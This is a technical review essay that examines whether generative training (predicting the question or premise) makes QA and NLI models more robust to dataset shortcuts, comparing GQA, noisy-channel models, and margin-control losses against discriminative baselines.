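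Their case therefore depends on how much there is to predict. They write that GQA "leverages the greater amount of information in questions than answers". If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the right answer provides 0.69 nats of information. One of their CLEVR questions has 24 words and asks whether a green rubber object has the same shape as a gray thing to the right of a big purple object. A model may answer using only some of these details, but each colour, material and position has its own term in the generative loss, and one clue is unlikely to make all of them predictable.

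Not all of the remaining loss is useful, though. Many questions fit the same passage and answer, and no model can reliably predict whether the writer will choose "colour" or "shade". Even a model with the true probabilities would have a substantial loss on such words. Each example would still produce a gradient, but the gradients would cancel out over many examples. Some of the 9.2 nats in the worked example could come from this unpredictability, which training cannot remove.

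### The same joint distribution, split two ways

The probability of a question and answer together can be split in either order:

log p(q, a | c) = log p(a | c) + log p(q | a, c)

log p(q, a | c) = log p(q | c) + log p(a | q, c)

In the worked example, the first split gives a loss of 0.69 nats for the answer and 9.21 for the question, or 9.90 in total. In the second split, the probability of the question before the answer is known is the average of its two likelihoods, 0.000055, which gives a loss of 9.81. The right answer then adds 0.095, and the total is again 9.90.

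The discriminative loss is the negative of the last term in the second split. The generative loss is therefore the discriminative loss plus the loss for predicting the question from the context. Both splits describe the same joint distribution, so any benefit must come from how a finite model learns from finite data.

Adding a term for the question's probability to the loss would not prevent saturation if separate parameters modeled the question. *Discriminative models, not discriminative training* (Minka, 2005) describes a classifier that predicts the label from the input with one set of parameters and models the input with another. Training on the joint probability then splits into two independent problems. The label predictor learns the same parameters as it would under discriminative training, so in question answering it would still saturate.

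Scoring the question can affect the answers only if the two tasks share parameters. In GQA they do, because the decoder that learns to predict question words also ranks the candidate answers. Minka treats this sharing as a constraint. Removing it makes a model more flexible but leaves more uncertainty about the right parameter values. By that reasoning, a generative model should be most likely to have an advantage when training data are scarce, if its assumptions are roughly right.

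Experiments on word order confirm that equivalent factorisations can produce different trained models. A language model can predict each word from the words before it or from the words after it, and in theory the total loss is the same. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) found a small but very consistent difference between the two directions. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained forward and backward models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text. The backward models finished with losses 2.1% to 2.4% higher, although they did better on some multiple-choice tests. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on shuffled word orders had much higher losses than forward or backward models.

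One possible reason is that a relationship can be easier to compute in one direction than in the other. Zhang and colleagues compare this to multiplying two prime numbers, which is far easier than recovering them from their product. The same could be true of questions and answers, but the comparison doesn't show which order is easier for a given task or more robust to shortcuts.

### From noisy channels to question answering

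Researchers in machine translation were working backwards from outputs to inputs long before GQA. In the early 1990s, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, imagined that a French speaker first thinks of an English sentence e and then mentally translates it into the French sentence f. To translate f into English, their system looks for the e that maximises

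Pr(e) × Pr(f | e)

This is Bayes' rule without the denominator. Engineers call it a noisy-channel model because the same reasoning can recover a message from a distorted signal. Brown and colleagues admitted that it was "fanciful at best" as a description of how people translate.

They avoided modelling Pr(e | f) directly because their translation models were crude, not because of saturation. The models gave most of their probability to ungrammatical strings, so using one directly would have produced bad English. In the noisy-channel version, the translation model only has to measure how well the English sentence accounts for the French words, and a separate language model, Pr(e), gives grammatical English higher probability. This separation matters much less on SQuAD, where GQA takes its answers straight from the passage.

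*A Noisy-Channel Approach to Question Answering* (Echihabi and Marcu, 2003) applied the idea to questions. *Full Machine Translation for Factoid Question Answering* (España-Bonet and Comas, 2012) describes how the method worked. A search engine first retrieved sentences that might contain the answer, and the system reduced each one to a sequence of relevant words and grammatical tags. It then marked each suitable position in turn as the possible answer. Finally, it scored each marked sentence as a translation of the question, using one of Brown and colleagues' models. Lewis and Fan note that this method had no prior over answers.

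Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016) had a motive closer to Lewis and Fan's in *The Neural Noisy Channel*. A model that writes a sentence word by word can often predict the next word from the words it has already written, and so learn too little about the input. A noisy-channel model has to choose an output that accounts for the input. In both this problem and Lewis and Fan's, an easy clue makes the right output likely before the model has learned to use the rest of the input.

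Yu and colleagues tested the approach on writing news headlines, using three measures of how much the model's headline overlapped with the real one. With 1 million training pairs, the noisy-channel model beat the direct model on all three. With 3.8 million, it was ahead on one and behind on the other two. This fits the idea that the advantage depends on limited data, but the noisy-channel system also included a separate language model of headlines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the input.

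Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, later suggested that having to explain every input word could amplify the training signal when examples are few. But a stronger training signal on the task can't explain the gain in some of their experiments, where they gave the language model GPT-2 a handful of labelled texts as a prompt and left its parameters unchanged. In those experiments, the noisy-channel approach, which scores the text given the label, beat the best direct method by 3.1 percentage points on average.

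### Why GQA needs fine-tuning

In generative training, every example pairs a question with its right answer, so nothing directly teaches the decoder to make the question unlikely given a wrong answer. Lewis and Fan warn that the decoder can become good at predicting questions in general while ignoring the answer.

In the worked example, a decoder that ignored the answer might give "Earth" a probability of 0.055 under both candidates, the average of 0.10 and 0.01. The loss on the three words would rise by only 0.60 nats, from 9.21 to 9.81, but the two answers would be equally probable, and GQA could do no better than chance at choosing between them.

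*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) makes the general point that a model's penalty for "completely ignoring class information is negligible" compared with the loss from modelling the input. Knowing which of two equally likely answers is right can reduce the loss by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, on average. With ten equally likely answers, the limit is 2.3 nats. The loss from modelling a long question can be far larger, so a generative model can achieve a good training loss and still be bad at choosing answers.

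Lewis and Fan therefore add a second stage of training, in which the right answer competes with others. The loss is

L = −log [ p(q | a, c) p(a | c) / Σ_a′ p(q | a′, c) p(a′ | c) ]

where the sum runs over the 100 answers that the prior ranks highest. During this stage, the prior and the part of the encoder that doesn't depend on the answer stay frozen, which saves memory and makes training more stable. If the right answer is not among the 100, the model skips the question.

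By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets is p(a | q, c), calculated as if these 100 answers were the only possibilities, so the loss is discriminative. Each candidate's logit is the logarithm of its prior times its likelihood, and the gradient for the right answer's logit is again p − 1, which has size 1/11 in the worked example. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the question under the right answer and lowers it equally strongly under the distractor. For "object" and "falls", these two effects cancel wherever a parameter affects both likelihoods equally. "Earth" already separates the answers, and fine-tuning can widen that gap.

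When Lewis and Fan trained a model with this loss alone, it did much worse than GQA. They conclude that generative training first builds the connections between question, answer and context, and that fine-tuning then calibrates them. But the finished model has learned from both kinds of loss, and the fine-tuning loss saturates like the one they set out to replace.

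## What the question answering and inference experiments showed

Lewis and Fan tested their argument most directly by training models on questions that can be answered without reading them. They built three training sets from SQuAD, one each for questions whose answers are numbers, dates and people. Each training passage contains only one item of the relevant type, so a model can answer every date question by finding the only date in the passage. The test passages contain several dates, so the model has to use the question to choose between them. Each training and test set has roughly 1,000 questions.

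The saturation argument should be at its strongest here, because there are no minority examples to push a model towards the question.

Lewis and Fan compared GQA with two discriminative models, BiDAF and QANet, and with three baselines that ignore the question. The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Model | Uses the question | Numbers | Dates | People |
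|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random item of the right type | No | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| First item of the right type | No | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| GQA's answer prior alone | No | 37.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| BiDAF | Yes | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet | Yes | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA | Yes | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

BiDAF and QANet had the question available but did only slightly better than a rule that picks the first item of the right type. On numbers and people, GQA's prior beat both of them without seeing the question at all. The complete GQA model beat QANet by 22.8 to 26.5 points. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error on each score is only about 1.6 points, so luck cannot explain the difference. (The random baseline has identical scores on all three sets, which looks like a copying mistake, but nothing depends on it.)

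### Was it the loss?

GQA differs from BiDAF and QANet in much more than its loss. Its pretrained language model is a big advantage when there are only 1,000 questions to learn from. Lewis and Fan mention no comparable pretraining for the two baselines.

Lewis and Fan's results on the full SQuAD dataset suggest how much this could matter. They report F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference. BiDAF scores 77.3, and a version with an extra attention layer and ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations much like GQA's, scores 85.8. They give no result for that version on the biased subsets, where it would have been a much fairer comparison.

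GQA's inputs may also have helped. Lewis and Fan added the article's title to the end of each passage, and GQA can use a word's distance from the candidate answer. That distance alone might be enough to choose between several dates in many test passages. Choosing this way does use the question, but much more shallowly than working out who denied what in the James Bond example.

The natural control is GQA itself, trained with only the discriminative loss. Lewis and Fan did train such a model, but they report its score only on the full SQuAD dataset:

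| Version of GQA | Exact match on SQuAD development questions |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 76.8 |
| Without discriminative fine-tuning | 72.3 |
| Without answer-dependent reading of the passage | 72.2 |
| Without copying from the passage | 71.9 |
| Without generative training | 64.5 |

Generative training therefore appears to add 12.3 points and fine-tuning 4.5. But GQA's 64.5 with discriminative training is lower than the 67.7 that BiDAF, an older discriminative model, scored on the same questions. GQA's architecture was built to generate questions and may be hard to train by comparing answers, so its low score doesn't show that discriminative training is worse in general.

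Lewis and Fan don't say, even in the appendix, whether they fine-tuned the models they trained on the biased subsets. On those subsets, the right answer is the only date or number among the 100 candidates, so a model could also achieve a low fine-tuning loss by picking it without using the question. If they did fine-tune, GQA kept using the question after a second stage of training that did little to encourage it. If they didn't, the scores come from generative training alone.

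An independent replication could settle some of this. Lewis and Fan promised to release their code in the conference version of their abstract, but a search for the paper's title found neither the code nor a replication.

### Distractor sentences

AdversarialSQuAD tests models trained on ordinary SQuAD questions. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built it by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. In one example, the question is what city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. The added sentence, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881," shares many words with the question but is about another person and another year.

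To make these sentences, a program changes the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites, then invents an answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the right answer. The harder version of the test, AddSent, uses whichever of up to five sentences gives the model the worst score, while AddOneSent uses one picked at random.

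The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because anyone is likely to make a mistake at least once in five attempts. On AddOneSent, which avoids this problem, people scored 89.2.

GQA scored 47.3 on AddSent and 57.8 on AddOneSent. Lewis and Fan write that it beats the best previous work "by up to 2.1 F1", but that is its lead over QANet. The best earlier model in their table scored 46.6 and 56.0, so GQA leads by 0.7 and 1.8 points. Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and leads of this size could easily be due to chance.

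The table also omits stronger results. Lewis and Fan give 46.6 and 56.0 as the scores of the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, but Jia and Liang measured those scores on an earlier model, the Mnemonic Reader, and *QANet* (2018) also attributes them to that model. *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2017) reported that the newer model beat previous systems by more than 6% on both tests. Even if that is a relative gain over the earlier model, it implies scores of at least 49.4 and 59.4. *FusionNet* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) had already reported 51.4 and 60.7 with another discriminative model. GQA was therefore not the most robust model on this test, although Lewis and Fan believed it was.

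It also did not lose less accuracy than its rivals. Its F1 fell by about 36 points between ordinary questions and AddSent, compared with 32 for the original Mnemonic Reader. The difference between a high score and a small drop matters for later models too. A version of the pretrained model BERT got the best AddSent score in the experiments of *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), which attributes that score largely to better performance on ordinary questions.

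GQA's lead of more than 20 points on the biased subsets almost disappeared here, possibly because the distraction was of a different type. If GQA had learned to look for question words near a candidate answer, that habit would help it choose among several unrelated dates but would mislead it when someone deliberately puts the question's words next to a wrong answer. The training data may also have contributed. The discriminative models in this comparison had trained on all of SQuAD, where many passages contain more than one plausible answer, so they had some reason to learn to use the question.

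Changing the training data can help a discriminative model considerably. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a discriminative model's performance on AddSent rose by 36.46% after its developers added varied distractors to the training passages and improved the model itself.

### Ordinary questions, images and whole articles

On the standard SQuAD test, GQA reached 77.1 exact match and 83.9 F1. The best single model in Lewis and Fan's comparison, from September 2018, reached 79.5 and 86.6. GQA answered 97.7% of CLEVR's image questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 76.6% for a standard visual question answering model. MAC, a discriminative model designed for step-by-step reasoning, scored 98.9%.

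These results show that a model can learn to generate questions without losing much accuracy. They provide little evidence about robustness, because the test questions contain the same regularities as the training questions.

A more revealing experiment tested the models on entire Wikipedia articles instead of just the paragraph that contains the answer. GQA scored 78.4 F1, even though it had trained only on single paragraphs. Weaver, the best discriminative model in the comparison, scored 75.9 after training on whole articles and only 69.7 after training on single paragraphs. On the ordinary task, the two models had scored almost the same, with 83.7 for GQA and 82.4 for Weaver.

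Saturation is probably not the main reason for this advantage, which GQA would have even if the discriminative loss never flattened. A discriminative model trained on single paragraphs learns to compare the candidates within a paragraph. It can be very confident in the best date in a paragraph unrelated to the question, because its training included no such paragraphs. GQA can compare the question's probability between paragraphs as well as within them. If the question is about gravity, its words will be improbable given any answer in a paragraph about Newton's childhood.

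### Predicting the premise in natural language inference

The same idea applies more cleanly to natural language inference, where a model takes one sentence (the premise) as true and judges another (the hypothesis). The known shortcuts, such as negation words, are mostly in the hypothesis, so a model that has to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label can't succeed by noticing a negation word.

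Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, started from this idea but considered it too hard to model every possible premise. They used Bayes' rule to rewrite the generative objective for a premise P, hypothesis H and label y:

log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

They treated the middle term as a constant. The remaining terms reward a model for being more confident in the label with the premise than without it. If the model already gives the right label a probability of 0.99 from the hypothesis alone, the premise can add at most 0.01 nats.

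A second classifier predicts the label from the hypothesis alone, and training adjusts the main model's representation of the hypothesis to make that prediction fail. The main model is still a discriminative classifier with the same architecture as the baseline, so the comparison isolates the change in training.

In a toy problem, the premise and hypothesis were single letters, and the right label depended on whether they matched, but every matching training example also had an extra "c" in the hypothesis. The ordinary classifier relied on the "c" and scored 50% when it was absent, while the new method scored 100% with a strong enough penalty.

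Results on real data were weaker. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI, a large inference dataset with many such shortcuts, and tested on 12 others. The method improved accuracy on nine, but by less than 2 points on eight of those. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each test dataset, using labelled examples from it. On SNLI-hard, a set of SNLI test questions that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, accuracy fell by 1.75 points. A second method, which paired hypotheses with random premises, improved accuracy on only five of the 12 datasets and lowered it by 12.4 points on SNLI-hard.

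### The real generative test

Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, did train models to generate the premise word by word. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model, BART, either to predict the label or to generate the premise from the hypothesis and label. The two resulting models are much more closely matched than GQA and the models it was compared with.

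| Training of BART | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI | MultiNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 90.8 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Generative, equal prior for every label | 70.8 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Generative, prior learned from the hypothesis | 84.4 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 60.8 |
| Generative, then discriminative fine-tuning | 86.3 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 76.5 |

With equal priors, the generative model did about as well on the hard questions as on the ordinary ones, so it had stopped relying on the hypothesis alone. But on the hard questions, where that shortcut fails, it was still less accurate than the discriminative model, by 8 points on SNLI and 15 on MultiNLI.

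The third row makes it doubtful that generative training removed the bias. That model still predicts the premise generatively, but its prior comes from a classifier that uses only the hypothesis. The gap between ordinary and hard SNLI questions grows to 17 points, compared with 10 for the discriminative model. Most of the protection against the bias therefore came from setting the priors equal.

Asael and colleagues explain why with a proof. By Bayes' rule, averaging a generative model's label probabilities over all the premises it could generate for a hypothesis gives the prior. If the prior is equal across labels, the hypothesis alone therefore favours no label. The proof doesn't involve gradients, and it would hold for a loss that never saturates.

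Adding a discriminative training stage, as Lewis and Fan had done, gave the best results. During this stage, Asael and colleagues kept the hypothesis-only prior fixed in the loss, which weakened the pressure on the generative part to learn the shortcut. For testing, they replaced it with a prior that gave each label equal probability. This model beat the discriminative model by about 1 point on SNLI-hard but trailed it by about 2 on MultiNLI-hard.

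Other shortcuts were harder to handle. When a premise and hypothesis share many words, models often conclude that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Asael and colleagues trained a generative model to fill in the words that the two sentences don't share. On questions where word overlap is misleading, it scored 65.6% before fine-tuning and 75.0% after, while the discriminative model scored 79.7%. On HANS, a dataset designed to expose this shortcut, the generative model before fine-tuning scored between 50.7% and 57.7% on three types of question, where guessing would give 50%. The discriminative model scored between 55.5% and 80.7%. Asael and colleagues suggest that HANS was unusually unfamiliar to the generative model because it had trained on sentences with most words hidden, and HANS leaves almost none to hide.

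They also explain why training a model to generate premises is so inefficient. Given the hypothesis "the woman is young" and the label "contradiction", their model wrote about an elderly woman on a bench with her legs crossed. For "entailment", it wrote about a young woman in a black shirt and jeans. Only "elderly" and "young" matter to the label, but the loss also covers the bench, the legs and the clothes. When people highlighted the words that justified each label in one dataset, they marked fewer than 21% of the words in the premise. Lewis and Fan treat every additional word as useful to learn, but in this task most are not.

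Generative training did outperform discriminative training when the shortcut was strong enough. Asael and colleagues put a marker before each hypothesis. The marker revealed the right label in a chosen fraction of training examples and was random in the rest. As that fraction rose, the discriminative model became steadily worse on hard questions without the marker, while the generative model barely changed and was ahead at the highest fractions. The shortcut in the biased SQuAD subsets is similarly strong, since it never fails in training. Natural shortcuts are usually weaker. On SNLI, for example, a classifier that reads only the hypothesis is right about 70% of the time.

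### Generating the hypothesis, with a loss that never flattens

*Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a model, GenNLI, to predict the hypothesis from the premise and label. This was more accurate than predicting the premise, at 82.2% against 77.1% on SNLI, but it offers no obvious protection from shortcuts in the hypothesis. If "nobody" is common in contradictions, a model that generates hypotheses will learn that too, and will favour "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

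Ding and colleagues use "robust" to mean that a model copes with small, noisy or unbalanced training sets. They left adversarial tests for future work. With 100 SNLI training examples per label, GenNLI scored 50.6%. Two discriminative models without language model pretraining scored 44.1% and 46.7%, and the pretrained RoBERTa scored 49.3%. With the full training set, all three beat GenNLI, and RoBERTa reached 91.7%. The architectures differed, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss either.

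Some of the noise results are also hard to interpret. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset with two labels, GenNLI scored 58.8% after Ding and colleagues flipped half of the training labels, which left the labels with no information about the right answers. They used the same clean questions to choose the model and to measure its accuracy, which may partly explain the score.

Their comparison of fine-tuning losses is more useful for the question of saturation, because the model and data stay the same. One of these losses, which they call infinilog, leaves the right answer out of the sum in cross-entropy:

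L = −z_a + log Σ_{k≠a} exp(z_k)

Here z_k is the log-likelihood of the hypothesis under label k. The gradient on the right answer's logit is always −1, instead of p − 1, so it is as large when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.999 as when it gives it 0.5.

| Fine-tuning loss | Gradient as confidence grows | SNLI accuracy | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Shrinks towards 0 | 80.7 | 60.5 |
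| Hinge | Exactly 0 once the margin passes 1 | 81.1 | 62.2 |
| Softmax-margin | Shrinks towards 0, but later | 81.9 | 62.2 |
| Infinilog | Stays the same size | 82.2 | 62.6 |

Infinilog beat cross-entropy by 1.5 and 2.1 points, which is consistent with the saturation argument. But the hinge loss, which saturates completely, also beat cross-entropy. Hinge and softmax-margin both require a larger margin before their gradients shrink, and that may be enough to explain their gains. The scores also come from ordinary test questions, so they don't measure whether any of the losses reduces reliance on shortcuts.

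Ding and colleagues also repeated Lewis and Fan's ablation. Without generative training, GenNLI's accuracy fell by 2.1 points on SNLI and 2.3 on RTE, far less than GQA's 12.3-point drop. GenNLI chooses between two or three labels rather than 100 spans of text, which may make it easier to train discriminatively. Either way, the large drop seems specific to GQA or its task.

### Choosing passages for multi-hop questions

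The later result that most resembles GQA's comes from questions that require two passages. *Generative Context Pair Selection for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Dua, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question that asks when a certain basketball team's university was founded. One passage names the university and another gives its founding year, 1838. A misleading third passage describes a different university in almost the same words, with the year 1938.

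Their system first selects a pair of passages, then passes it to a separate model that finds the answer. They compared a standard selector, which scores each pair given the question, with a generative one, which scores the question given each pair. Both used T5-base, a pretrained model with 220 million parameters.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several passages, misleading passages reduced the standard selector's accuracy from 95.3% to 91.4% and the generative selector's from 97.5% to 96.3%. The F1 of the final answers fell from 79.5 to 76.0 with the standard selector and from 81.9 to 80.1 with the generative one. Because both selectors used the same pretrained model, this comparison is better evidence for the generative approach's robustness than GQA's small lead on AdversarialSQuAD.

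However, a second table in the same paper gives the discriminative passage selector an accuracy of 96.3% with misleading passages, the same as the generative one, and Dua and colleagues don't explain why the figures differ. The fall in the final answers' F1 fits the lower figure better, since a selector that still chose the right passages should have caused little harm.

The generative selector was trained to make the question likely given the right passages and each question word unlikely given randomly chosen wrong pairs. GQA's loss had no term for wrong pairs until fine-tuning. The improvement could therefore come from generating the question, from the way the loss uses wrong pairs, or from both.

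When Dua and colleagues had the models select individual sentences instead of pairs of passages, misleading text lowered the generative selector's accuracy by only 1.4 points and the discriminative selector's by 6.7. But the discriminative selector was still more accurate after these drops, at 90.9% against 89.2%.

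## The argument that the preferred solution, not lost gradient, is to blame

On the saturation account, a model misses the core feature because it stops learning from examples it already answers confidently. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue instead that cross-entropy leads gradient descent towards one particular solution, which can favour the shortcut even when a core feature fits every training example. If they are right, more gradient or more training would not help, because the model would only get closer to that solution.

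### Where training is heading

Data are separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. When a linear model is trained on such data without weight decay, its weights keep growing. But its decisions depend only on the ratios between the weights, which can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear model these proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution. Writing m_i for the margin on example i, that solution is

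minimise ‖w‖² subject to m_i ≥ 1 for every training example

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It can be read as a cost: among all the ways to give every example a margin of at least 1, the maximum-margin solution uses the smallest weights.

A feature with large values needs only a small weight to produce a large margin. Suppose that on every example the shortcut has the value 10, the core feature has the value 1, and both favour the right answer. The weights that are smallest by this measure for a given margin are in the ratio 10 to 1, so the shortcut contributes 100 times as much to the margin. Fading gradients don't cause this imbalance. Every gradient step from zero points in the same direction, so a loss that never flattened would give the same ratio.

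Training approaches the maximum-margin solution very slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from the solution is typically proportional to 1/log t, which shrinks much more slowly. A model can therefore have a very small loss and still be some way from the solution.

### A task with a perfect core feature

Puli and colleagues built a task in which nothing forces a model to use the shortcut. The label y is 1 or −1, and each example is a list of 300 numbers:

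x = [10z, y, δ]

The first number is the shortcut, where z equals the label y in 90% of training examples and −y in the rest. In the test data, the shortcut is right only 10% of the time. The second number is the label itself, so it is a perfect core feature. The other 298 numbers, δ, are random noise.

They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data and a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but after 50,000 passes through the data its test accuracy was still below 40%. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The model had used the shortcut for most of its training examples and memorised the noise in the others.

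A weight of 1 on the core feature would have classified everything correctly, so the model can't have failed for lack of parameters. It also had fewer weights than examples, so an excess of parameters doesn't explain the failure either. A small neural network trained on 3,000 examples of a 100-number version of the task failed in the same way.

However, the failure depends on the amount of noise available. With 200 numbers instead of 300, the linear model still put some weight on the shortcut but scored 100% on the test.

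### Why the shortcut can be cheaper

With the core feature alone, the model needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so the squared weight is 1. With the shortcut, it needs a weight of only 0.1 to give the majority examples the same margin, so the squared weight is 0.01, but the minority examples are left with margins of −1. The model has to raise each of those margins by 2, and it can use the noise to do so.

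Each example has its own random pattern of noise. If the noise weights are a multiple of the sum of the minority examples' patterns (each multiplied by its label), the margins of those examples rise in proportion to the number of noise features. The same weights change the majority examples' margins only in proportion to the square root of that number, because their patterns are unrelated. With k minority examples and d noise features, the weights needed for memorising have a squared norm of about 4k/d. For 10 minority examples and 298 noise features, the weights for the shortcut and the memorised noise together have a squared norm of about 0.14, much less than 1, before any allowance for chance overlaps between patterns.

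Theorem 1 in Puli and colleagues makes this precise. Let n be the number of examples, d the length of each list, and B the size of the shortcut, which was 10 above. If

k < n/10,  d ≥ C₁ k log(3n)  and  B > C₂ √(d/k)

for certain constants C₁ and C₂, and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin solution than the core feature does. Accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance.

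The theorem doesn't cover the experiment that motivates it. The constants in the proof make C₁ about 5.6 million, so 1,000 examples with 100 exceptions would need lists of more than 4 billion numbers. Proofs of this type often have very loose constants, but a rough estimate of the weights also casts doubt on whether the result applies to the experiment. With 100 minority examples and 298 noise features, combining the shortcut and noise as the proof does requires weights of size about 1.35, which is more than the core feature alone requires. Other combinations might need smaller weights, so the estimate doesn't settle which solution has the smallest. But it's possible that the trained model failed because it was still far from the maximum-margin solution.

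### Equal margins

In the maximum-margin solution, every margin is at least 1, but some can be much larger than others. Theorem 2 shows that when there are more training examples than weights, a linear model that gives every example in this task exactly the same positive margin must, with probability 1, use only the core feature.

Any weight on the shortcut raises the majority margins and lowers the minority ones. To make the margins equal again, the noise weights would have to cancel the difference exactly on all 1,000 examples, and 298 weights on random numbers can't do that. The core feature has the same strength on every example, so it needs no correction.

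This guarantee does not hold for large neural networks, which have enough parameters to equalise the margins in many ways. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that equal margins still help.

### Penalising excess confidence

The proposed remedy is called margin control. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, if only slightly, whereas a margin-control loss falls until the margin reaches a target and then rises. Training on an example whose margin is above the target therefore reduces that margin.

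The simplest version to follow is the "stitched" loss. With ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) for ordinary cross-entropy and u for the target, it is

L(m) = ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, and ℓ(2u − m) if m > u

The loss is symmetric about the target margin u. With u = 1, an example with a margin of 2 has the same loss as one with a margin of 0, about 0.69, and a gradient of magnitude 0.5 pushes its margin down. Cross-entropy would push the same example's margin up, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12.

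A "damped" version instead multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows:

L(m) = ℓ( m × (1 − σ(m/T)) ), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

The loss is lowest when the real margin is about 1.28T, where the damped margin peaks at 0.278T. A third version adds a penalty of λ log(1 + m²) to cross-entropy, and the fourth adds λm², which is spectral decoupling.

All four methods work on the linear task, because a model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the majority examples than on the minority ones. Reducing the large margins makes the shortcut less useful. The stitched loss, the log penalty and spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes, and the damped loss came close.

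### Photographs and online comments

Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of particular demographic groups act as shortcuts. They chose each method's settings once by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and once by accuracy averaged over the classes, which doesn't. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two runs.

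| Loss | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CivilComments, with | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Damped | 79.4 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
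| Stitched | 81.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 66.0 |

All four margin-control losses beat cross-entropy in every column. Without group labels, they beat it by 5 to 19 points and also beat Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. More than three quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class, so Puli and colleagues gave the margin-control losses separate settings for each class, but they made no such adjustment for cross-entropy. Some of the gain may come from correcting the class imbalance, as with the earlier results for spectral decoupling on CelebA. Two runs are also very few given cross-entropy's standard deviation of 9.4 points on CelebA.

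On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. It exceeded 60% with only two of the eight combinations, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, although Puli and colleagues retuned those losses for each combination. The 72.8% in the table is far above the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary training on the same dataset.

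Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay have an effect similar to margin control, because they make training too unstable for the margins to grow. Their best cross-entropy model came from the 13th pass through the data, when its loss was about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.67 for the right answer and a gradient of about 0.33. The model had never become confident enough for its gradients to fade, so the saturation account also predicts that these settings would help.

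Weight decay doesn't generally solve the problem either. In the linear task with 800 numbers per example, a tiny amount raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger amounts lowered it below what the model reached without weight decay. Penalizing large weights favours whichever feature needs the smallest weights, which in that task was the shortcut.

### The dispute with gradient starvation

Puli and colleagues say that gradient starvation cannot explain their results. The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to its own group of examples. In a linear model, this implies that the dot product of any two examples is near zero. In the linear task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut have a dot product of about 101, and the shortcut contributes 100 of that. The assumption fails badly, yet spectral decoupling still raises test accuracy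 from below 40% to 100%.

This is a fair objection to using the theorem to explain the linear task. It is a weaker objection to the explanation of why the penalty works, because Pezeshki and colleagues derived that part without assuming weak coupling. With their penalty, every example settles where 1 − p = λm, and so at the same margin. The earlier theory already implied the equal margins that Puli and colleagues offer as the alternative explanation.

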